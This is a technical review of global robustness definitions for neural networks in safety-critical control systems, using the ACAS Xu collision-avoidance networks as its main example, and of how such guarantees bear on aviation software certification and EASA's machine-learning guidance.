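# Global robustness of neural networks in safety-critical cyber-physical systems and its role in certification

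## Neural networks in physical control systems and what certification asks of them

A cyber-physical system is a system in which software reads sensors and acts on physical equipment, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. Some of that software now includes neural networks, which are functions learned from examples rather than written as rules by a programmer. If a failure could kill someone, the product normally needs a regulator's approval, called certification, before anyone uses it. Neural networks are hard to certify because the regulator needs grounds for trusting them on inputs that no test included. Global robustness is one property that could supply those grounds. A network is globally robust if a small change to any input it may receive, tested or untested, changes the output by no more than a stated amount.

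Most work on this problem concerns networks that developers train beforehand and then freeze, so their parameters stay the same in service. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the US aviation regulator, calls these networks static models.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine, the controller turns the measurement into a command, the machine responds, and the sensors measure again. One turn of the loop comes down to three equations, which Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, give in a slightly more general form:

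yₜ = h(sₜ)

uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, uₜ)

The state sₜ might be an aircraft's position and speed at time t. The sensors h produce the measurement yₜ, the controller κ compares it with a target rₜ and issues the command uₜ, and the physics g determines the next state. The next measurement depends on that state, so a slightly wrong command changes the controller's next input.

A network can serve two main roles in this loop, perception and decision. In perception, it turns raw sensor data into something the controller can use, for example a camera image into the distance to the car ahead. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that recognises airport signs. In decision, the network acts as κ, taking a short list of numbers that describe the situation and returning a command. Proving something about all inputs is much easier for a decision network, because it may have only five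 inputs, each with a known range. An image consists of many thousands of numbers, and nobody can write a formula for "every picture of a runway sign".

### ACAS Xu, a table turned into a network

The standard example of a decision network comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second the system takes in seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
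- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the best score is selected. The five are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), a weak left or weak right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or strong right turn (3 degrees per second).

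The designers computed the scores in advance by dynamic programming, an optimisation method that finds the best action for every state on a grid, and stored them in a table. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned version with 120 million states and five scores for each, a little over 2 GB. A modern computer can easily handle that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version that would run on older equipment and estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

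Julian and colleagues' network needed 2.4 MB. It gave a different advisory from the table in about 2% of the table's states, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were slightly rarer with the network (about 1.27 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.55). They attributed this to the network's smooth interpolation between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry. The network was also fifty times slower, so they split it into 45 small networks with five inputs each, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Over 10 million encounters, these smaller networks and an updated table had nearly the same collision rate.

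Researchers have studied the 45 networks intensively ever since, but aircraft do not fly with them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes them as an alternative design, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operational logic still consists of tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the current tables and found 92% to 99% agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% where it orders a turn. The comparison is not quite fair, because the current tables hold nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, far more than the table the networks learned from. Boniol and colleagues also compressed each table into 2 to 3 MB without error, using a data structure that merges repeated patterns. This makes the memory argument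 for a network look weaker than it did in 2018, even though the compressed tables store only the winning advisory, not the scores, and so cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

### What the network computes, and what counts as a small change

The ACAS Xu networks are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and replaces every negative result with zero. That replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For an input x and k hidden layers,

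z₀ = x

zᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k

f(x) = Wₖ₊₁ zₖ + bₖ₊₁

Training sets the network's weights, which are then frozen. For any given pattern of which units are at zero and which are positive, the network is linear, so the whole function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

A perturbation changes an input x to a nearby x′. Its size is usually measured by the maximum norm, ‖x − x′‖∞, the largest change in any single coordinate. A perturbation bound δ therefore allows every coordinate to move by up to δ at the same time. Developers usually rescale the inputs first, so that feet and radians become comparable. If each ACAS Xu input has a range of length one after scaling, δ = 0.01 lets the distance shift by about 600 feet and the intruder's direction by 3.6 degrees. Whether it makes sense to pair those two errors depends on the sensors, which the norm does not take into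 account.

A toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four hidden units:

p = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and q = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

v = max(0, p + 3q) and w = max(0, 2q − p)

The outputs are v and −2v − w. At the input (1, 0) they equal 4 and −9. Moving each coordinate by 0.1, to (1.1, −0.1), changes them to 4.6 and −10.6, so the second output shifts by 1.6, which is sixteen times δ. At (−1, 0), every unit is at zero, and no perturbation of 0.1 changes the outputs. Someone who tested the network only there would conclude that it was perfectly stable.

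Fink and colleagues list sensor noise, environmental disturbances and modelling errors as sources of perturbation, along with malicious attacks. Noise follows some distribution, so an engineer can ask how often it causes harm. ACAS Xu allows for noise by taking a weighted average of the scores over the states the aircraft might be in. An attacker looks for the most harmful change available, however unlikely it would be as noise. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. A guarantee for every perturbation up to δ covers both noise and attacks within that bound. The traffic-light change may well exceed δ, because recolouring one pixel can be a large change in the maximum norm even if a human would hardly notice it.

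A robustness proof is a mathematical guarantee, usually computed by a program, that a property of this kind holds. The program is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. A program that pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer is typically sound but incomplete. Its ranges are certain to contain the true outputs but may be too wide to settle the property, in which case it returns "unknown". Complete methods can need far more computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a search procedure for ReLU networks that can split a problem into cases according to whether a unit's output is zero or positive. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex needed to split on far fewer units in practice, although some questions still took many hours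 and others ran out of time. A program can also lose soundness through its implementation. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that rounding errors left them without a strict guarantee.

### How regulators approve conventional software

Certification of an aircraft system starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers grade each failure condition by its consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the method in *AC 25.1309-1B*. Under the US rule 14 CFR 25.1309 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. The limits are weaker for hazardous conditions and weaker still for major ones.

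The grade determines how much work the software needs. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains the two main standards. ARP4754A covers the whole system, including its requirements, architecture and the integration of its parts. DO-178C covers the software, with levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) recognises DO-178C, and Europe has a close counterpart. The FAA describes the guidance as objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met.

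Much of that evidence concerns the path from requirement to code. Suppose a warning is required to sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a line that checks both conditions. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and back, which is called traceability, and a tester can derive test cases from the requirement without looking at the code.

In coverage analysis, reviewers first check that the tests exercise every requirement, then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. The simplest measure counts executed statements. The most demanding one, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the warning, the tester has to vary the altitude alone and then the gear alone. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), code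 that the tests never reached means that a requirement is missing or that the program does something nobody specified.

### Why learned behaviour does not fit

The code of an ACAS Xu network multiplies matrices and sets negative numbers to zero, and contains nothing specific to intruder aircraft. The network's behaviour depends on about 13,000 weights and biases, and nobody can say which of them make the aircraft turn left. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the problem starts earlier, with the requirements. Conventional requirements are written as "shall" statements, whereas a network's intended behaviour emerges from its training data.

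Intended behaviour is hard to specify even for ACAS Xu, which, unlike a perception network, has a reference table that can serve as the specification. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that sensible collision-avoidance networks should have, for instance that an intruder close by and approaching from the left should trigger a strong right turn. When Boniol and colleagues checked these properties against the operational tables, four failed on at least one table. Either the tables are wrong in places or the properties are, and there is no mathematical way to tell which.

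Code coverage fails for a different reason. A conventional program takes different branches for different inputs, so an unexecuted branch reveals untested behavior. A neural network runs practically the same instructions for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input reached 100% code coverage. Measuring coverage by units instead of lines helps only a little. A handful of inputs might switch each of the 300 ReLUs on at least once and off at least once, but the output depends on which ReLUs are on together, and those inputs would test only a few of the combinations that can occur.

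Dmitriev and colleagues do find a route to certification at level D, one step above "no safety effect". They classify the trained network as a low-level requirement, and the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D. This approach is legitimate, but it works because the stakes at that level are low. *Runway Sign Classifier* attempts level C, where those objectives do apply. It relies on a test data set for several of them, describes tracing some requirements as practically infeasible, and omits structural coverage as unrepresentative.

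Testing can be conclusive for a table because a table is finite, and Boniol and colleagues checked their compressed version against every entry. A network accepts any real numbers within its range, so agreement at the grid points does not show how it behaves between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) measured how much random testing can miss. They simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight. Each batch of 1.5 million produced about 17 near collisions, but none in the whole run occurred when the aircraft receiving advisories was flying faster than 452 feet per second. Bak and Tran then worked backwards from collision states and found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

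More simulation might eventually have caught that failure and still missed others. The approval has to hold across the operational design domain (ODD), the documented conditions under which the component must work. Agogino and colleagues therefore include robustness to unseen and disturbed inputs among the properties that need evidence. Developers and regulators both find it difficult to say what evidence would cover inputs nobody has tried.

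## What global robustness means

The simplest robustness claim concerns a single input. Take one input x₀, say the readings from one encounter between two aircraft, let every coordinate move by up to the perturbation bound δ, and ask how far the output can move. If F is the network and Fⱼ is its j-th output, then F is locally robust at x₀ when

for every x in X: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, then |Fⱼ(x) − Fⱼ(x₀)| ≤ ε

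X is the input domain, the set of all inputs the claim covers, and the output variation bound ε is the largest output change the claim allows. For a network that picks a label, the usual local definition drops ε and requires x and x₀ to get the same label.

In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked the numerical version on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, with δ = 0.018. The property held with ε = 0.01 at three of the inputs, but required 0.02 at the fourth and 0.03 at the fifth. These results give no bound for a sixth input. Local checks also require someone to choose δ for each input, because an input deep inside the region for one label should tolerate more change than an input near the edge.

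The problem is worse for a controller, because it constantly receives new inputs. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, point out that most systems could not compute a new local guarantee for each input while running. Such guarantees also would not help with a claim like "no collision in the next three seconds", which depends on future inputs.

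### The definition for numerical outputs

Global robustness does away with the fixed input. In Wang and colleagues' definition, output j of the network is (δ, ε)-globally robust on X when

for all x and x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, then |Fⱼ(x) − Fⱼ(x′)| ≤ ε

Because x and x′ can both be anywhere in X, global robustness amounts to local robustness at every point of X with the same δ and ε. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition with δ and ε swapped. Its example is adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different commands.

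Everything depends on the two numbers. The output of a ReLU network has no jumps, so on a bounded domain every such network is globally robust for any δ, provided ε is large enough. Calling a network "globally robust" without giving δ and ε therefore says nothing. The usual approach is to fix δ and look for the smallest ε that works:

ε(δ) = the maximum of |Fⱼ(x) − Fⱼ(x′)| over all x and x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

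For an ACAS Xu network, X is a box with one range for each of the five inputs. Some input combinations in the box may be physically impossible. If the worst pair includes one of them, ε may be pessimistic, but it is still valid. A box that is too small is more dangerous, because the guarantee does not cover inputs outside it.

Choosing X is hard for images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) that a property over all possible pixel values covers meaningless noise as well as pictures, and that a formal description of the meaningful pictures generally does not exist. Li, Zhao and colleagues attempt such a description in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) with probabilistic programs, which describe inputs by how likely they are. Their guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the description is.

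### A function that passes four local checks

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the gap between local and global robustness. Writing relu(z) for max(0, z), let

f(x) = relu(20(x − 0.5)) − relu(20(x − 0.55)) for x between 0 and 1

Suppose x is the speed at which a car is closing on the car ahead, scaled from 0 to 1, and f(x) is the brake command, from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking. Up to x = 0.5, both ReLUs are at zero and the car does not brake. Between 0.5 and 0.55, only the left-hand ReLU is positive, so the command rises with a slope of 20. From 0.55 on, the two slopes cancel and the command stays at 1.

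A tester sets δ = 0.01 and checks the inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The command is always 0 near the first two and always 1 near the last two, so all four checks find no change, and they would find none even with δ = 0.15. But f(0.52) is 0.4 and f(0.53) is 0.6, so changing the input by 0.01 can change the command by 0.2. Since the slope never exceeds 20, no two inputs within δ = 0.01 of each other give commands that differ by more than 0.2, so the global ε is 0.2.

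Each of the four checks was correct about its own neighbourhood, but they all missed a ramp that takes up a twentieth of the domain. With δ = 0.01, a local check finds a change only if x lies between 0.49 and 0.56, so four randomly drawn values of x would all miss that window about 75% of the time. Running more checks easily fixes this when the network has only one input. But if a five-input network had a steep patch that appeared only when every input fell inside a window that narrow, a random check would find it about once in 600,000 tries.

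Local proofs can add up to a global one if they cover the whole domain. One way is to place test inputs on a grid with spacing 2δ and prove at each one that no change of up to 2δ moves the output by more than ε/2. Any x is then within δ of some grid point, and any x′ within δ of x is within 2δ of that point. Both outputs are within ε/2 of the output at the grid point, so they are within ε of each other. For δ = 0.01, this takes 50 proofs for a network with one input and about 312 million for a network with five. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of proofs has more than 1,300 digits. A single local proof can also be slow, and those that Katz and colleagues ran took from seconds to over ten hours.

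### Why it takes two runs

Global robustness can only be checked by comparing two runs of a program. A brake command of 0.4 at x = 0.52 is acceptable on its own, and so is 0.6 at x = 0.53, but together they violate the requirement if outputs for such close inputs may differ by at most ε = 0.1. By contrast, a single run with an output of 1.2 is enough to violate a requirement that the brake command never exceed 1. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls global robustness a 2-safety property, which is a kind of hyperproperty, meaning a property that relates several runs.

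Local robustness also compares two outputs, but x₀ is known in advance, so a verifier can compute the network's output at x₀ beforehand, which leaves only one unknown run. Global robustness has no such fixed reference point, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) gives this as the reason global specifications have to compare several inputs. To prove global robustness, a verifier usually has to reason about two copies of the network at once, which is much of the reason these proofs take more computation than local ones.

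It also means the property does not fit the usual format of a test case, which pairs an input with its expected output. A tester could run the network on thousands of inputs and find every output acceptable without ever comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs.

In a control loop, the two inputs may be the true state and a noisy sensor's reading of it, or two measurements taken a moment apart. The definition covers both cases, provided both inputs lie in X and go to the same network. ACAS Xu can violate the second condition because it has 45 networks, and a slight change in the time to loss of vertical separation can switch which one is used. Bounding how much each network's output can change does not bound the difference between the outputs of two networks.

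### How ε relates to the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that it can show over its domain:

L = the largest value of |F(x) − F(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖∞ over all x ≠ x′ in X

If L is known, ε(δ) is at most L × δ for every δ. In the brake example L is 20, and 20 × 0.01 gives the 0.2 found above. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's toy network, one output moved by sixteen times δ at one input. That output is no steeper on any of the network's other linear pieces, so its L is 16.

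A small ε does not imply a small L. If the brake ramp rose by only 0.2, but over a width of 0.0001, ε would still be 0.2 for δ = 0.01. The slope would be 2,000, so the Lipschitz bound L × δ would be 20, a hundred times larger than ε. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya et al., 2021) shows that, for local robustness, a Lipschitz bound always gives a (δ, ε) bound, but some networks meet the (δ, ε) bound and fail the Lipschitz one. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports the same relation for a drone controller.

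Whether an engineer should prefer an (input, output) guarantee or a Lipschitz bound depends on the sensors. If sensor errors of 0.01 are normal, a tiny, steep jump in the output is no worse than a gradual rise of 0.2 over an input change of 0.01, and an L of 2,000 exaggerates the danger. But a better sensor doesn't improve a (0.01, 0.2) guarantee, whereas with L = 20, halving the sensor error halves the bound on the output change.

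Errors larger than δ are easier to handle. When X is a box, two inputs 3δ apart can be joined by three steps of length δ, so their outputs differ by at most 3ε. By the same chaining, a Lipschitz inequality that holds for every pair of inputs within δ of each other holds for all pairs, whatever δ is, as Wurm (2024) remarks in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*.

### Why the plain definition fails for classifiers

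An ACAS Xu network computes five scores, but it serves as a classifier because the aircraft acts on the advisory with the best score. No useful classifier can meet the obvious requirement that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same label.

If X is connected (all in one piece, as a box is) and a classifier meets the requirement for some δ above zero, then it gives every input in X the same label. Any two inputs a and b in X are joined by a chain of inputs in X, each within δ of the next. The label cannot change from one input in the chain to the next, so a and b have the same label. This is true however small δ is, because a smaller δ only makes the chain longer.

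Any classifier that uses two labels therefore has inputs that are arbitrarily close together but have different labels. Repeatedly halving the interval between two differently labeled inputs finds them. Suppose the car brakes whenever f(x) is above 0.5, which happens when x is above 0.525. The label is "coast" at 0 and "brake" at 1. The midpoint, 0.5, gives "coast", so the label changes between 0.5 and 1. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives "brake", so the label changes between 0.5 and 0.75. After ten halvings, the ends of the interval are less than 0.001 apart and still have different labels, and the halving can continue indefinitely.

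*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the plain definition unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) argues a related point from continuity. A function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot jump, but a classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one label has a finite Lipschitz constant. The term "Lipschitz classifier" usually means that the classifier's scores have a finite Lipschitz constant.

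There are some loopholes, none of them very helpful:

- The domain may not be connected. Some earlier methods, which Athavale and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, split the inputs by a categorical feature and compare only inputs in the same category. But within each category the walk still works, so all inputs there must share a label.
- The inputs may be digital, in which case the domain is really a set of separate points. The walk still works as long as neighbouring points are no more than δ apart. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) deals with discretised inputs and still limits its definition to confident predictions.
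- The scores may tie. Wurm shows that a network can pass if its two top scores are exactly equal along a strip between the regions, wide enough that either label counts as correct there. He adds that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network.

One solution is to bound changes in the scores instead of changes in the label, as Katz and colleagues did in 2017. If no score can change by more than ε, the top score falls by at most ε and any other rises by at most ε, so a label that leads by more than 2ε keeps its lead. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a bound on score changes does not capture whether the label changes, which is what matters for a classifier. The objection seems right for smaller leads, where the bound cannot rule out a change of label. The 2ε threshold may also be too cautious, because the largest fall in the top score and the largest rise in another need not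 happen together.

Other researchers have instead adapted the definition to labels. All their versions exempt some inputs near a boundary, but they differ in which inputs they exempt and what the network should do there. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness, so a network may meet one paper's definition but not another's. Anyone who offers global robustness as evidence to a regulator has to say which definition they are using.

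### Letting the network abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, which means "no answer". The network is globally robust if, for any two inputs within δ of each other, it gives both the same label or outputs ⊥ for at least one. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because a walk from one label to another can pass through a strip of inputs where the output is ⊥. For the braking car with δ = 0.01, the network can meet this definition by outputting ⊥ only for inputs from 0.52 to 0.53, which is 1% of the domain.

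The network abstains unless the highest score leads by enough that, given a Lipschitz bound on the scores, no input change of up to δ/2 could alter which label wins. Checking changes of up to δ/2 is enough to prevent two inputs δ apart from passing this test with different labels, because the point halfway between them would be within δ/2 of each and would then need both labels.

The drawback is that the network gives no answer for some inputs. Even a network that always abstains meets the definition. Leino and colleagues hope that a well-trained network will abstain only on inputs unlike any real data. That is plausible for photographs, since few real ones lie halfway between a cat and a truck, but much less so for physical states. A closing speed that rises smoothly from 0.4 to 0.6 must pass through the strip from 0.52 to 0.53, where the network abstains, although two successive measurements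 may fall on either side of it.

The car must act while the network abstains, so it needs a fallback, perhaps gentle braking. Together, the network and the fallback form a classifier with at least two actions on a connected domain, so the impossibility argument applies to the combination. At some speed, a tiny change still switches the car from coasting to gentle braking. Abstaining still helps because a small change can no longer take the network straight from "coast" to "brake", and the designer can choose a fallback that is safe at the boundary with either action.

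### Guarantees for confident predictions only

Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition needs no extra output. It relies on the confidence that a network already reports. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. Given a threshold κ, the network is globally robust if

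for all x and x′ in X: if x and x′ are within δ of each other and conf(x) > κ, then x and x′ get the same label

A good network should be unsure near a decision boundary, so inputs whose labels could flip under a small change should fall below the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues note that without a threshold, only degenerate networks that give every input the same label would count as globally robust. They also allow a separate δ for each input coordinate, so an engineer does not have to equate errors in feet with errors in degrees.

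This form is asymmetric because only the prediction for x has to be confident. Two years later, Athavale and colleagues came to regard that as too strict. In their example, a network labels a picture of a dog "dog" with 95% confidence, but after a few pixels are changed, it labels the picture "cat" with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, the asymmetric definition counts this as a violation, even though a system that rejects every prediction below 80% would never act on the "cat" label. The symmetric definition also requires conf(x′) > κ, so only two confident, conflicting predictions count as a violation.

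Any network that meets the asymmetric version also meets the symmetric one, but the converse is false. Athavale and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input, x, and two output scores, x and 0. Its label changes at x = 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3, about 1.1, from zero in either direction. The two confident regions are about 2.2 apart, so with δ = 1.5, no two confident inputs with different labels are within δ of each other, and the symmetric version holds. The asymmetric version fails because the network is confident at x = 1.1 but gives the other label at x′ = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away.

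The symmetric version is equivalent to abstention, because replacing every answer at or below the threshold with ⊥ turns the condition into exactly Leino and colleagues' definition. Like that definition, it is useful only if the system around the network discards unsure answers and has something safe to do instead. The asymmetric version is stronger, because if the network is confident about a noisy reading and the noise is within δ, it would have given the same label to the true value. Under the symmetric version, such noise can turn an unsure answer into a confident one with a different label, though it can never turn one confident label into another.

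The definitions also differ in how many inputs they must exclude. For the braking car, the asymmetric version must exclude every input within 0.01 of the switch, from 0.515 to 0.535, which is 2% of the domain. The symmetric version must exclude only the 1% strip that the abstaining network used.

A weakness of both versions is that confidence depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying the scores of the two-score network by ten changes neither the labels nor the distance from each input to the boundary. But the confidence then exceeds 0.75 once x is about 0.11 away from zero, and with δ = 1.5 the network fails even the symmetric version. A threshold of 0.75 can thus be strict for one network and lax for another that makes identical decisions. Judging such a guarantee requires knowing how much of the domain, and how much of normal operation, lies above the threshold.

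### Finding the smallest safe lead

A developer who has to pick a confidence threshold may pick badly. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen turn the question round and ask for the lowest threshold at which the guarantee holds, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. They measure confidence in an input's label c as its lead over the best rival:

lead(x, c) = score of c − highest score of any other label

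The minimal bound for label c is the smallest lead m such that no allowed perturbation can change the label of any input labelled c with a lead of at least m. In the braking car, let the score for "brake" be f(x) and the score for "coast" be 1 − f(x). At x = 0.535, f is 0.7 and "brake" leads by 0.4. Lowering x by 0.01 brings it to the switching point at 0.525, where the scores tie, so any lead above 0.4 is safe. This threshold of 0.4 equals 2ε, so the cautious estimate from the score bound is exact for this function.

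Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's definition also allows several kinds of small change, including shifts, changes in brightness, blacked-out patches and changes measured in the maximum norm. A targeted version rules out only particular mistakes. In their example, a developer accepts the classification changing from dog to cat, but not from dog to truck. For collision avoidance, one might accept a change from a weak left turn to a strong left turn, but not to a strong right.

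The drawback is that one bad input can set the bound for a whole label. If a meaningless pattern of noise has a high lead and a small change overturns its label, m has to be higher than that lead. The guarantee is still true, but it may cover few of the pictures that matter. Multiplying all the scores by ten also increases the lead, as it does softmax confidence, so a lower m does not by itself show that one network is more robust than another.

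### Counting the inputs that are robust

Another approach is to measure the share of inputs at which the network is locally robust, instead of requiring local robustness at every input. With δ = 0.01, the braking car is locally robust everywhere except within 0.01 of its switch, so the share is 98%. This avoids the impossibility argument because it allows some failures near the boundary.

*gRoMA* (2023) computes a probabilistic global robustness score for each output label. It argues that a safety-critical system can be robust enough if it is sufficiently unlikely to encounter an adversarial input, in which a small change causes a mistake. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) instead requires that, for two random inputs within δ of each other, the ratio of output change to input change stay below a set limit with high probability.

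This share depends on how the inputs are drawn. The 98% figure is based on every closing speed from 0 to 1 being equally likely. But control systems may spend much of their time near a point where their output switches. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room close to the temperature at which the heating goes on and off. A car that stays near x = 0.525 would be in the remaining 2% nearly all the time.

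It also matters whether only the input is chosen at random or the change to it is too. When Casadio and colleagues applied random perturbations to images of clothing and traffic signs, the networks satisfied the robustness conditions more than 98% of the time. But for networks with ordinary training, a proof program could confirm for only 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs that no perturbation within the bound changed the label. An input may keep its label under thousands of random changes and still have one nearby change that alters it. The high figure may be the relevant one for sensor noise, but it does not show that a network is safe from an attacker.

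### Robustness is not correctness

None of the definitions above requires a network's output to be correct, so a network can meet any of them while being wrong on every input. For example, a network that returns the same command for every input is perfectly robust. Its ε is zero for every δ, its Lipschitz constant is zero, and it meets even the plain definition for classifiers, but it is useless as a brake controller. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, a robustness guarantee only shows that it stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

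The usual remedy for classifiers is to measure accuracy and robustness together. Robust accuracy at δ is the probability that a classifier labels a randomly drawn input correctly and that no change to the input of up to δ alters the label. Both a constant classifier, which is usually wrong, and an accurate but fragile one, whose correct labels change under small perturbations, score badly. The measured value is still an average over the sampled inputs, so it has all the limits of a proportion.

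For numerical outputs, global robustness can do something more useful: it can stretch the evidence from tests. Let g(x) be the output that the requirements call for. Suppose a tester has found that the network's error at x₀ is at most e, and let γ be the most that the required output changes within δ of x₀. Then for any untested x within δ of x₀,

|F(x) − g(x)| ≤ |F(x) − F(x₀)| + |F(x₀) − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)| ≤ ε + e + γ

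For a network trained on a table, such as ACAS Xu, a global ε therefore limits how much the network's output can vary between the grid points. But the sum is small only if all three terms are small, and γ depends on how smooth the required behaviour is, not on the network.

A network's output should sometimes change abruptly. With the gear up, a correct program for the landing-gear warning jumps from silent to sounding at 500 feet, so it violates global robustness for every δ unless ε allows for the full jump. A network that is globally robust with a small ε would therefore have to be wrong near 500 feet. If the required output jumps from 0 to 1 and the network's output can change by at most ε across the jump, its error on at least one side is at least (1 − ε)/2, which is 0.4 when ε = 0.2.

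A slightly blurred threshold may do no harm when a network issues warnings, but it can be dangerous when the network steers. If an obstacle is directly ahead, a hard left and a hard right may be equally good, but a smooth transition between them includes driving straight into the obstacle. Casadio and colleagues note a milder version of the problem in image data, where some pictures are so ambiguous that a small change should ideally change the label. Training a network to be robust around many such pictures can make it less accurate.

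An engineer who knows where the network's output can legitimately switch, for instance at 500 feet, can split the domain there and claim global robustness separately on each side. Pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the split then need a separate argument, and the regulator has to agree that the switch belongs there.

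## What aviation and other safety rules ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which lists in detail what a developer should show before a neural network is used in flight. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The paper is not legally binding. In the foreword, EASA describes it as a basis for future formal rules and says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

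Most entries in the paper pair an objective, which states what the applicant should show, with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes the evidence EASA expects to accept. For global robustness, the objective covers every condition in which the network has to work, but the anticipated evidence is a set of cases.

### EASA's objectives

The objectives below relate most directly to robustness. Those marked LM concern the trained network, and those marked IMP concern the version installed in the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model.

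| Objective | What the applicant should show | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | How stable the learning algorithm is | Analysis of how training data, random starting weights and training settings affect the result |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Verification cases with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Test cases, including adversarial ones and inputs unlike the training data; perhaps formal methods |
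| LM-16 | That verification of the trained model is complete | Several checks, one of them that the stability work covered the whole ODD |
| IMP-06 | That conversion for the aircraft has not harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the installed version | The same kinds of cases as for LM-12 |

"Formal methods" here means mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system, including the robustness proofs described earlier.

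*MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024), the summary of a research project for EASA, explains that EASA uses "stability" for regular inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the standards bodies ISO and IEC tend to call both robustness. Global robustness limits the effect of small changes to any input, so it is closer to what EASA calls stability.

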